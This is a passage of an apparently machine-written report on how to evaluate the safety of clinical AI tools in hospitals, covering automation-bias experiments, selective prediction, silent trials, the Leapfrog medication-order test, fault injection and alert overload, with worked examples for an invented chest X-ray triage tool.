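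Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports further criticisms from the scholar Michelle Mello: the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, and patients who no longer visit a doctor for renewals lose a chance to get preventive care. The state has since begun an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published after the May results. The pilot was then still in its first phase, with physicians checking the system's work, so its results don't yet cover renewals made without that check.

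### Which designs could find the missed patients

The studies differ most in how they checked the patients whom the tool cleared.

| Study | Check on cleared patients | Cases it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One radiologist, then cancer diagnoses over two years | Cancers that appear later |
| Córdoba breast trial | Two radiologists reading without AI | Cancers that both approaches missed |
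| NHS chest X-ray trial | The ordinary radiology report, with expert review of disagreements | Findings that the tool and the radiologist both missed |
| ChatGPT Health study | Clinicians' answers to written cases | Harm to real users |
| Utah pilot | Doctronic's physicians, using the system's information | Problems that the patient didn't mention |

Only MASAI followed patients long enough for missed disease to appear by itself. It also had a randomised control group. Even if follow-up finds only some of the missed cancers, the same share should go unfound in both groups, so the comparison is still fair. A study that relies on a second reader has no similar way to account for findings that the reader and the tool both miss.

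Chest X-ray studies would also need long follow-up, since a missed lung cancer might take a year or more to appear. LungIMPACT tracked patients through to their CT scans and cancer diagnoses, so researchers could do the same for the 12,422 patients whose X-rays the NHS tool classified as normal, without having them reread.

The best evidence therefore concerns the most cautious rule, since a radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. To test just as rigorously whether mammograms can go unread, researchers would have to randomly assign women with low scores to one reader or none, then count the interval cancers in each group. If the rate were 1 per 1,000 women with one reader and 1.4 per 1,000 with none, a trial would need about 118,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice as many women in total as MASAI enrolled.

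## Testing whether the reviewing clinician catches the error

In most of these services, a clinician still reviews at least some of the tool's output, so patients' safety depends on whether the clinician notices when the tool is wrong. Automation bias makes clinicians less likely to notice. An assessor can measure its effect by giving clinicians a series of cases with errors planted in some of the tool's outputs, without telling them which.

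### Planting errors among correct outputs

Suppose the invented X-ray tool only advises, so a radiologist reads every film. The hospital collects 50 critical films that the tool flags and 50 that it misses, and mixes them with several hundred non-critical films. One group of radiologists reads all the films with the tool's scores, and a similar group reads the same films without them.

| Critical films | Found without the tool | Found with the tool |
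|---|---|---|
| 50 that the tool flags | 45 (90%) | 49 (98%) |
| 50 that the tool misses | 35 (70%) | 25 (50%) |
| All 100 | 80 | 74 |

The radiologists who see the tool's scores correct 25 of its 50 dangerous errors and accept the other 25. The radiologists without the tool miss 15 of the same films, so only ten of the accepted errors are new. Without this comparison, the hospital would blame the tool for all 25 misses. The tool also prevents four misses among the films it flags.

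The totals depend on how many wrong outputs the hospital planted. In ordinary use the tool misses ten critical films in 200, rather than half of them as in the test. At that rate, radiologists would find about 178 of the 200 without the tool and 191 with it, so a tool that looks harmful in the test would help in practice. The assessor should report each row separately, then weight the rows by how often each kind of output occurs.

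This calculation assumes that radiologists catch rare errors as well as frequent ones, which is doubtful. Radiologists learn to distrust a tool that gives a wrong score every few minutes, but they may stop checking if they haven't seen a wrong score for a month. Sánchez describes a test in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even in this test, wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be with a good tool.

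Clinicians who know they are in a test may look harder than usual, or less hard because no patient can come to harm. To reduce this effect, the invented hospital could ask radiologists to agree to occasional test films, then mix old films into their ordinary lists. A colleague would have to intercept the reports before anyone acted on them, and no real patient's film should wait behind a test film.

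### Asking the same clinician twice

A cheaper design has each clinician answer a question alone, see the tool's output and then answer again. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test CORA, an LLM system that searches medical texts and cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. After seeing CORA's output, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

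Chanda and colleagues also calculated two rates that an assessor could measure. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. The second rate matters more for safety, but it comes from only 48 decisions, in 17 of which the physician gave up a correct answer.

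Those 17 are 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the decisions in which wrong advice could have misled a physician who was right. A published rate of automation bias may therefore be low only because its denominator includes decisions in which the bias could not have occurred. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of about 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and cites rates of 6% to 11% from other areas of medicine. Time pressure didn't make the pathologists' reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. A test without time pressure could therefore underestimate the harm even if it measured the frequency of errors correctly.

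The published counts also imply that six of the 23 newly wrong answers came from physicians whose correct first answer matched CORA's. Some people evidently change a correct answer on a second look regardless of the tool's advice. A comparison group that answers twice without a tool would show how often this happens.

None of these counts separates trivial errors from dangerous ones, so an assessor would also have to grade each accepted error for harm.

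### When the tool withholds its answer

Deferring a case to a clinician relies on the clinician doing as well as they would without the tool. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. They read real cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. For each patient, they judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was contributing, and chose treatments.

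Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with a model's predictions. For half the clinicians, chosen at random, the software replaced the unreliable predictions with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the unreliable predictions, which were right about 10% of the time.

| | No model | Wrong outputs shown | Wrong outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
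| Missed diagnoses, as a share of conditions present | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, as a share of conditions absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatments | 64% | 53% | 58% |

Withholding the wrong outputs restored most of the lost diagnostic accuracy, but only by reducing false diagnoses. Clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses than they did with no model (46% compared with 39%), although that increase could be due to chance. They also missed 35% more treatments, which is harder to attribute to chance. Withholding the wrong outputs was no better than showing them for a hospital worried mainly about missed disease.

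Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to answer a question about the message's meaning correctly before continuing. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the hidden ones. The three cases without the model always came first, so tiredness could also explain part of the difference.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose by hand which of the model's 135 predictions to withhold. They withheld 28, nearly all of them wrong. A rule used in practice would have to work without the correct diagnoses, so it would show clinicians the model's confident errors and hide some correct predictions. The study therefore tests how clinicians respond when withholding is almost perfect, and results in practice would probably be worse.

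Showing every prediction still helped slightly overall, because clinicians did better on the other 107, where the model was mostly right. Weighting the two groups by size gives an accuracy of about 77% with no model, 79% with every prediction shown and 81% with the unreliable ones withheld. These averages don't show the rise in missed diagnoses. The invented hospital should therefore compare how many critical films radiologists miss when the tool defers with how many they miss when they read the same films without the tool.

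### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, who identified the AI Clinician's four unsafe choices, later tested whether physicians would stop such advice. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), they put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis. The physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system, and chose again. They also decided whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

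The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves and made two of them unsafe. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts cases where the physician didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior doctor would stop it. For about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations, the physician neither stopped the recommendation nor asked for a senior opinion. The nurse then tried to persuade each physician to accept one of the unsafe recommendations, and two junior physicians gave in.

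Physicians also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe, physicians reviewing 1,000 recommendations would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Stopping safe advice may do little harm when the physician's own dose is reasonable, but it removes most of the tool's benefit.

Several features of the simulation made errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, there was no time limit, and physicians knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. Asking physicians about stopping the recommendation also prompted them to look for danger. The 83% figure would probably be lower on a busy ward with a dose that was only moderately wrong.

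Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, ran an experiment with 228 US critical care physicians, using a real model's recommendations in six difficult cases. Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the model, they would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time. They clearly corrected many of the model's errors, but this comparison doesn't show whether they did better than they would have without it.

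### Physicians trained to question AI

Physicians can still miss AI errors after training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

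The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. The advice contained errors for only three of the six patients, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in first-choice accuracy on the misleading cases was about 29 percentage points.

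The trial compared physicians who got bad advice from ChatGPT with physicians who got good advice, so part of that gap is due to the good advice helping. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much was due to the bad advice doing harm. The trial also can't show how much the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Two studies in Kenya show how clinicians respond to an LLM's advice about real patients. Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers. These clinicians have a three-year diploma, and they diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the patient's record to GPT-4o and returns advice. In the first version, the clinician clicked a button to ask for advice.

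In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 in which clinicians had used the tool. They found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%), 37 of which raised a major safety concern. The clinician appeared to adopt the advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, so clinicians appeared to stop only 48 of the 115 harmful responses. Follow-up found no resulting harm to any patient, but with only 67 cases, the true rate of harm could still be about 4.5%.

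The paper contrasts how often clinicians followed harmful advice (58%) with how often they followed beneficial advice (22%), but the two percentages aren't comparable. When the team re-examined the major concerns, they found that most were omissions, such as the LLM endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians could "adopt" that advice by leaving their plan unchanged, whereas following beneficial advice meant changing it. The comparison may therefore show mainly that clinicians tend to stick with their first decision, not that they prefer bad advice.

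This also means the LLM didn't cause all 67 errors. In some cases it failed to correct an error the clinician had already made. One reviewer contributed ten of the 37 major concerns, so the number of serious errors is uncertain too.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

Penda's second version checks every visit automatically and marks its advice green, yellow or red. The clinician has to open a red alert before continuing. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits, some with this version and some without. Independent physicians who read the records found that clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Nearly all of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

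*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed in 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate, and were neutral about the rest. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

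Clinicians most likely made most of the 716 unjustified decisions by ignoring good advice or following only part of it, which is the opposite of automation bias. Only 42 of the 1,000 alerts contained unsafe or inappropriate advice, so even if clinicians had mishandled all 42, at least 674 of the unjustified decisions were responses to other advice, nearly all of it good. Physicians in the NOHARM study similarly left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested. The experts may also have been too strict, since they didn't know everything the clinician knew about the patient.

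Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a small benefit or a rare serious harm. Unsafe advice that clinicians accepted a few times in 1,000 alerts could injure patients without changing the overall result.

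### How far a hospital can rely on review

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that clinician review is not a dependable safeguard and that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an AI tool rates a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious, but the doctor judges it harmless. Following the tool may lead to a needless biopsy, while overruling it means writing a justification and risking a lawsuit if the tool turns out to be right. The doctor therefore has a reason to agree with the tool even without automation bias.

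Clinicians may not learn from experience which outputs to distrust. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had labelled as more or less likely to respond to a drug. The labels were meaningless, but the physicians generally went on trusting them, even though they saw each patient's result immediately. They had no other information about the patients, so doctors with a full record might do better. But on a real ward, doctors often wouldn't see the result at all.

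Other evidence shows that review stops many errors. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Black Box Warning* cites another in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, so they presumably rejected it in the rest. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study of nearly 800 people in which physicians diagnosed skin conditions as accurately as before even when an AI tool gave them wrong advice with a convincing explanation.

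These results differ partly because some errors are easier to notice. A clinician correcting a note remembers the conversation, and an intensive care physician knows that a huge dose of vasopressor is dangerous when blood pressure is already high. A radiologist looking at a faint shadow has less information for judging whether the tool is right. Omissions are also harder to spot than wrong statements, because the reviewer has to think of what is missing.

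A hospital therefore can't use a catch rate measured on another task, but it can calculate the rate it needs. The invented tool misses 5% of critical films at its original threshold. If the tool only advises, and the hospital wants no more than 1% of critical films to go unnoticed, radiologists have to catch at least 80% of the tool's misses. The 83% from the sepsis simulation would be just enough, leaving 0.85% of critical films unnoticed. The 64.6% from the dermatology study would leave 1.8%.

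Chen and colleagues found that correcting an LLM can lead to new errors, so catching an error may not remove the danger.

### Explanations and uncertainty displays

Explanations can make bad advice more persuasive, although they are meant to help clinicians recognise it. *AI Consilium* cites one study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased predictions, and another in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors. In the sepsis simulation, physicians looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't pay more attention to the explanations.

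Average accuracy can hide this problem. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, adding explanations to a tool's predictions raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but 20 of them did worse. An assessor should therefore measure the effect of explanations separately for cases where the tool is wrong.

Citations have a similar weakness. When CORA was wrong, physicians kept a correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if they thought none did. Physicians rated the sources themselves, so those whom CORA had already convinced may have rated them more generously. But the gap is large enough that a hospital should check whether its tool's citations support what it recommends.

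An uncertainty display can help with borderline cases, but it may make a confident error harder to catch. A radiologist who sees a score of 0.01% marked "high confidence" has even less reason to search the film for a collapsed lung. The selective prediction study shows that clinicians may respond to a warning in unexpected ways, so the hospital should test the exact wording with planted errors.

### A first opinion and a second reader

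Asking clinicians to commit to an opinion before they see the AI's output has better support. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians deferred more to the AI tool when they saw its answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a system in which a clinician and an AI each assess the patient independently and the AI then combines the two assessments. According to *AI Consilium*, clinicians in that trial did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion first or second, but didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

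Having clinicians record their own answer before they see the tool's doesn't fully prevent automation bias. Physicians in the CORA study wrote down their answers first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct ones when CORA disagreed. Seeing the tool's answer can also reinforce a clinician's mistake if the tool makes the same one. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which this happened when AI advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate.

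A second reader can catch errors that the first one accepts. If two radiologists each caught 65% of the tool's misses and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 88%, which is above the 80% that the invented hospital needs. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult films, so the gain would be smaller. It would shrink further if the second reader saw the tool's score or the first reader's report, because the same wrong information could mislead both.

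Having two radiologists read all 10,000 films would double the work. The hospital could instead have one radiologist read each film before seeing the score, and call in a second only when the first radiologist and the tool disagree. Most disagreements would come from the tool's 980 false positives, so the second radiologist would read roughly 1,000 films. This protects the patient when the first radiologist sees a collapsed lung that the tool misses, because the radiologist can't quietly defer to the score. If both miss it, they agree, and no second radiologist reads the film.

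## Testing the whole path in the hospital, before and after launch

A patient can go untreated even if the rule works and the radiologist is careful, because the film still has to reach the radiologist. In the invented X-ray example, the tool releases four of the 200 critical films at a cut-off of 0.3%. Suppose radiologists don't open six of the other 196 in time, and miss the finding on 19 of the remaining 190. Together, these failures leave 29 patients (14.5%) without the care they need in time, including 25 whose films the rule had correctly sent to a radiologist.

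The same numbers show which improvement would help most.

| Change | Critical patients missed |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Lower the cut-off so that the tool releases one critical film instead of four | About 26 |
| Halve the number of critical films that nobody opens in time | About 26 |
| Halve the share of findings that radiologists miss | About 20 |

Lowering the cut-off would save fewer than three patients, because radiologists would misread some of the three extra critical films or leave them unopened. It would also give radiologists more films to read, which could make them miss more at both later steps.

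### Sending simulated patients through the hospital

A tester can measure the later steps by sending simulated patients along the same path as real ones. In the invented hospital, the tester registers a fictitious patient in the live record system and attaches an old film of a collapsed lung. The tester then records when the tool scores the film, who gets the message, when a radiologist opens it and when someone phones the emergency department. The test ends after the doctor who takes the call describes what they would do next.

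Old films work better than made-up data, because a model may produce unusual output for a record unlike any real patient's. The fictitious patients need recognisable record numbers so that staff can remove them from the statistics afterwards. Someone also has to be ready to stop the test if it delays care for a real patient.

A few tests can miss a problem. If radiologists fail to open 3% of critical films in time, there is a 40% chance that 30 simulated patients will all go through without a delay. The tester should spread the tests over nights, weekends and holidays, since results from a Tuesday morning may not hold on a Sunday night.

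*An implementation framework and a feasibility evaluation* describes how researchers checked the delivery step of a system that emailed blood sugar results to a community mental health team. They compared individual alerts with the patients' records to check that each new result triggered an alert, that the right clinician received it in real time, and that it contained the right patient's name, number and result. A hospital would also need to check that the clinician opened the email and acted on it.

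The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) learned what can happen without such checks when the first of its hospitals began using a new record system in October 2020. The software sent orders with incomplete routing information to an "unknown queue" and didn't warn the clinicians who had placed them. Nextgov's *Routing Gap in VA Health Software Led to Patient Harm, Watchdog Says* (2022) reports that the queue had received more than 11,000 orders by June 2021, including 8,500 for radiology. MeriTalk reports that reviewers identified 149 adverse events, of which two were major, 52 moderate and 95 minor.

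*The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the department's inspector general (VA OIG), describes one of the major cases. A clinician ordered follow-up psychiatric care for a homeless patient at risk of suicide, but the order went into the queue and nobody scheduled the appointment. The patient later called a crisis line with a razor in hand and was then hospitalized.

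These were ordinary orders, but a message about a critical film could be lost the same way. A tester who sent only complete, correctly addressed orders would not have found the queue. Some simulated patients should therefore have a missing ward, a department that has changed its name or a doctor who has left the hospital.

### The Leapfrog test of medication orders

Since 2008, US hospitals have used simulated patients to test the software doctors use to order drugs. This software checks orders against stored rules and drug data, so it is simpler to test than a machine learning model. The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded by large employers and other purchasers of health care, runs the test as part of an annual survey, and almost 3,000 hospitals took it in 2024.

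In the test described in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020), a hospital downloads a set of fictitious patients, with their diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its own record system. A clinician then orders drugs for them and records whether the software warns about or blocks each order. Nearly all the dangerous orders come from real incidents in which patients were injured or died. The score is the percentage of dangerous orders that trigger a warning or a block, leaving out drugs the hospital doesn't stock.

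The hospital reports its own results, so the test includes some protection against cheating. Some orders are harmless and shouldn't trigger a warning, so a hospital that reports a warning for every order is disqualified. The hospital also has to finish within six hours, though most finish in two or three.

In the first results, reported in InformationWeek's *CPOE Systems Fail Leapfrog Test*, 214 hospitals tested between June 2008 and January 2010 missed half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones. Classen and colleagues found that the average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. Hospitals did best on basic checks, such as whether the patient is allergic to the drug, averaging 85.6%. They averaged only 46.1% on advanced checks, which compare the drug with details such as the patient's diagnosis, age or kidney function.

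More recent average scores are about 75%, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). The latest published figure is the share of hospitals that met the Leapfrog Group's standard, which rose from 66% in 2018 to 90% in 2025, according to the group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide* (2026). To meet the standard, a hospital's software must warn about at least 60% of common, serious prescribing errors (The Leapfrog Group, *Factsheet*, 2026), so a hospital can pass even if its software gives no warning for 40% of them.

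Co and colleagues compared the Medi-Span drug database with every warning switched on against the same database as hospitals had set it up. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the database.

| Dangerous order | Caught with every warning on | Average caught by hospitals in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 100% | 22% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
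| Two drugs that interact dangerously | 100% | 78% |
| Drug given by the wrong route | 50% | 95% |
| All the tested categories | 94% | 66% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81% |

Hospitals scored from 24% to 100% overall. The brand of record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores, so the differences probably come mainly from how each hospital set up its software. A buyer therefore can't rely on the manufacturer's result. This is the main reason to test a clinical prediction tool in each hospital that uses it.

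Switching on every warning would also be a problem, because doctors would get so many that they might stop reading them. The current test includes a category of trivial drug combinations for which the system shouldn't interrupt the doctor. The Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025) recommends completely blocking only the few orders that nothing could justify, such as injecting the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal canal.

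The test ends when the warning appears, so it doesn't show whether a doctor would cancel the order. Classen and colleagues cite a study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in their score. That suggests the test measures something that matters to patients, but hospitals with better software may also have more pharmacists or better training.

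### Silent trials

A silent trial, which hides the tool's output from clinicians, can expose a fault that testing on stored images misses. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which babies with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. When the team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

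The new patients were younger, and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG before running the model raised the AUROC to about 0.85. A person would hardly notice the difference, and a test on the stored JPEGs could not have revealed the problem.

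The silent trial also shows why sensitivity alone is a poor safety measure. The faulty model had a sensitivity of 100% because it flagged all 523 kidney scans, including the 387 without a blockage, and clinicians in a hospital would soon have ignored it.

The researchers had used the same patients to find and fix the fault, so the result of 0.85 did not come from an independent test. They therefore retrained the model and ran a second silent trial, in which its AUROC was about 0.91 and its sensitivity was 97%. But the 75 scans showing a blocked kidney came from only 28 patients, so the sensitivity is less certain than if each scan had come from a different patient.

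*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends also using a silent trial to estimate how many alerts a hospital should expect, before any clinician has to deal with them. Because nobody acts on the output during the trial, comparing the predictions with patients' outcomes is also a fair test of the predictions.

A silent trial hides the output from clinicians, so the last steps never happen and the trial can't reveal that messages go to someone off duty, that clinicians ignore them or that a reassuring score makes a radiologist less careful. *TRIAGE* therefore distinguishes silent trials from studies in which clinicians see the output. The second kind is needed to measure alert fatigue, extra workload and automation bias. The invented hospital could run a silent trial first, then send simulated patients through it, and finally let one department use the tool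 while radiologists still read every film.

The hospital should also decide in advance who can see the hidden scores and how soon. If a researcher notices that the tool has flagged a collapsed lung that no radiologist has reported, waiting until the end of the trial to tell a radiologist would be indefensible. Because telling the radiologist means the tool can affect that patient's care during a silent trial, the researcher should record each such case.

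Silent trials vary so much that having run one guarantees little. A review described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Some trials used measures with little clinical value, and others reported no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. In *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories*, a team ran a new alert silently in the live record system for only about 24 hours before switching it on. That is long enough to check that an alert appears in the right department, but not to count rare misses.

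### Causing faults on purpose

A fault test shows what happens when one of the hospital software's connections fails. Testers should use a copy of the system for faults that could affect real patients, and the live system only for faults that staff can reverse immediately.

| Fault | How to cause it | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Missing laboratory feed | Disconnect the blood results from a sepsis tool | The tool withholds its score and staff learn why |
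| Wrong patient link | Send a film whose name and record number belong to different patients | The system holds the film until a person confirms whose it is |
| Absent reviewer | Send a flag to a test account that nobody is watching | A deputy gets the case within a set time |
| System down | Stop the tool's server | Every film goes to a radiologist, and the screen says that the tool hasn't read it |

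A missing laboratory feed is dangerous when the software replaces missing values with typical ones. The model would then score a patient with a very high lactate level, a sign that tissues lack oxygen, as healthier than they are. The score would still appear on the screen, so nobody would have a reason to question it.

Linking a film to the wrong patient can harm two people. If a film of a collapsed lung goes into the record of a patient with a sprained ankle, the patient with the collapsed lung may get no treatment and the other could get a needless chest drain. The tool's accuracy does not prevent this, because the tool would still score the film correctly.

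When the system is down, the main danger is that staff can't tell a film the tool never analysed from one it cleared. The invented hospital could label each film as "flagged", "cleared" or "not analysed", and send the last group to a radiologist. It could also send a film with a known critical finding through the tool every 15 minutes and alert the technical staff if no flag comes back.

Faults can also come from small mistakes in the rules. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which alerts appeared when they shouldn't have or failed to appear when they should. A common cause was a list that wrongly included ways of giving a drug that don't deliver it to the whole body. For example, a reminder to prescribe a steroid might turn off when the patient is already taking one. If the list counts skin creams,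 a patient who uses a steroid cream but needs steroid tablets gets no reminder.

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* points out that alerts that once worked can stop working after a software update or a change in hospital policy. The hospital should therefore repeat its fault tests after every such change, which can take only minutes if the tests are automated. The team that watched its alert for 24 hours had also written automated tests of where the alert should appear, what should trigger it and what should happen when a clinician responds.

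### The case that nobody opens

No case should be released before someone has opened it. Some software removes old messages from a list after a set time, which can make an unread critical film look finished. The hypothetical hospital could keep each flagged film open until a named person records a decision.

The hospital also needs a time limit based on how fast the condition becomes dangerous. For a suspected collapsed lung, the software might message a second radiologist after 10 minutes and have the switchboard phone the emergency department after 20. The phone call is needed because a second message won't arrive if the messaging system has failed. The emergency doctor can then examine the patient without waiting for a radiologist.

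If this procedure got four of the six unopened critical films read, and radiologists still missed 10% of findings, the total number of missed patients would fall from 29 to about 25. It would also cause more interruptions, because the software can't distinguish unopened critical films from unopened false alarms.

### More alerts than people can handle

Small increases in the number of flags can cause long delays when reviewers are already busy. Suppose one radiologist can read six urgent films an hour and five arrive on average. In the simplest queueing model, where arrivals and reading times vary at random, the average wait is a/(r(r − a)) hours, where a is the number of films arriving per hour and r is the number the radiologist can read per hour. The average wait is therefore 5/(6 × 1) hours, or 50 minutes. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 5.5 an hour, it more than doubles to 110 minutes.

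| Urgent films per hour | Average wait | Share that wait more than an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 minutes | 31% |
| 5.5 | 110 minutes | 56% |
| 6 | Grows without limit | Approaches 100% |

A hospital that lowers its cut-off to avoid unsafe releases could therefore delay treatment for patients whom the tool already flagged. Before launch, it should use the number of flags in the silent trial to work out how many radiologists it needs at the busiest hours. If the queue still becomes too long, the safe response is to call in another reader or postpone routine work. Raising the cut-off would also shorten the wait, but it would release more of the critical films.

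Nurses face the same problem with alerts at the bedside. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires staff to check each one, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. Kaiser replied that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. The figure is only one nurse's estimate, but the hospital could easily measure how many alerts are false and how much time they take by recording what each check finds and how long it lasts.

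UC Davis Health, also in California, tried a chest sensor that sent alerts about changes in heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients before the sensor did. The hospital kept its existing monitors running during the trial, which let it compare them with the sensor. After about a year, it decided against the sensor because it found no clear advantage.

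Hospitals often track overrides, which are alerts that a clinician dismisses. A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that doctors overrode more than half of the alerts recommending a drug for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, often for good reasons, such as wanting to measure blood pressure again first.

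At its original 2% threshold, the invented tool flags 1,170 films, of which 980 are not critical. If radiologists dismiss all 980 and also five critical films, the override rate is 84%, but only the five critical dismissals matter for safety. To find them, an assessor has to read the dismissed films, or at least those of patients who later got worse.

The rate also depends on how researchers measure it. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* examined 11,428 alerts that appeared in a prescribing system without interrupting the doctor. The researchers checked whether the problem behind each alert was still there later, rather than counting clicks. The problem had gone for 56.1% of all alerts, 80.9% of alerts about drug interactions and 39.9% of alerts about drugs that may be unsuitable for the patient. Some of these problems would probably have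 gone away without an alert, for example because the patient finished a course of treatment.

### When an alert becomes an order

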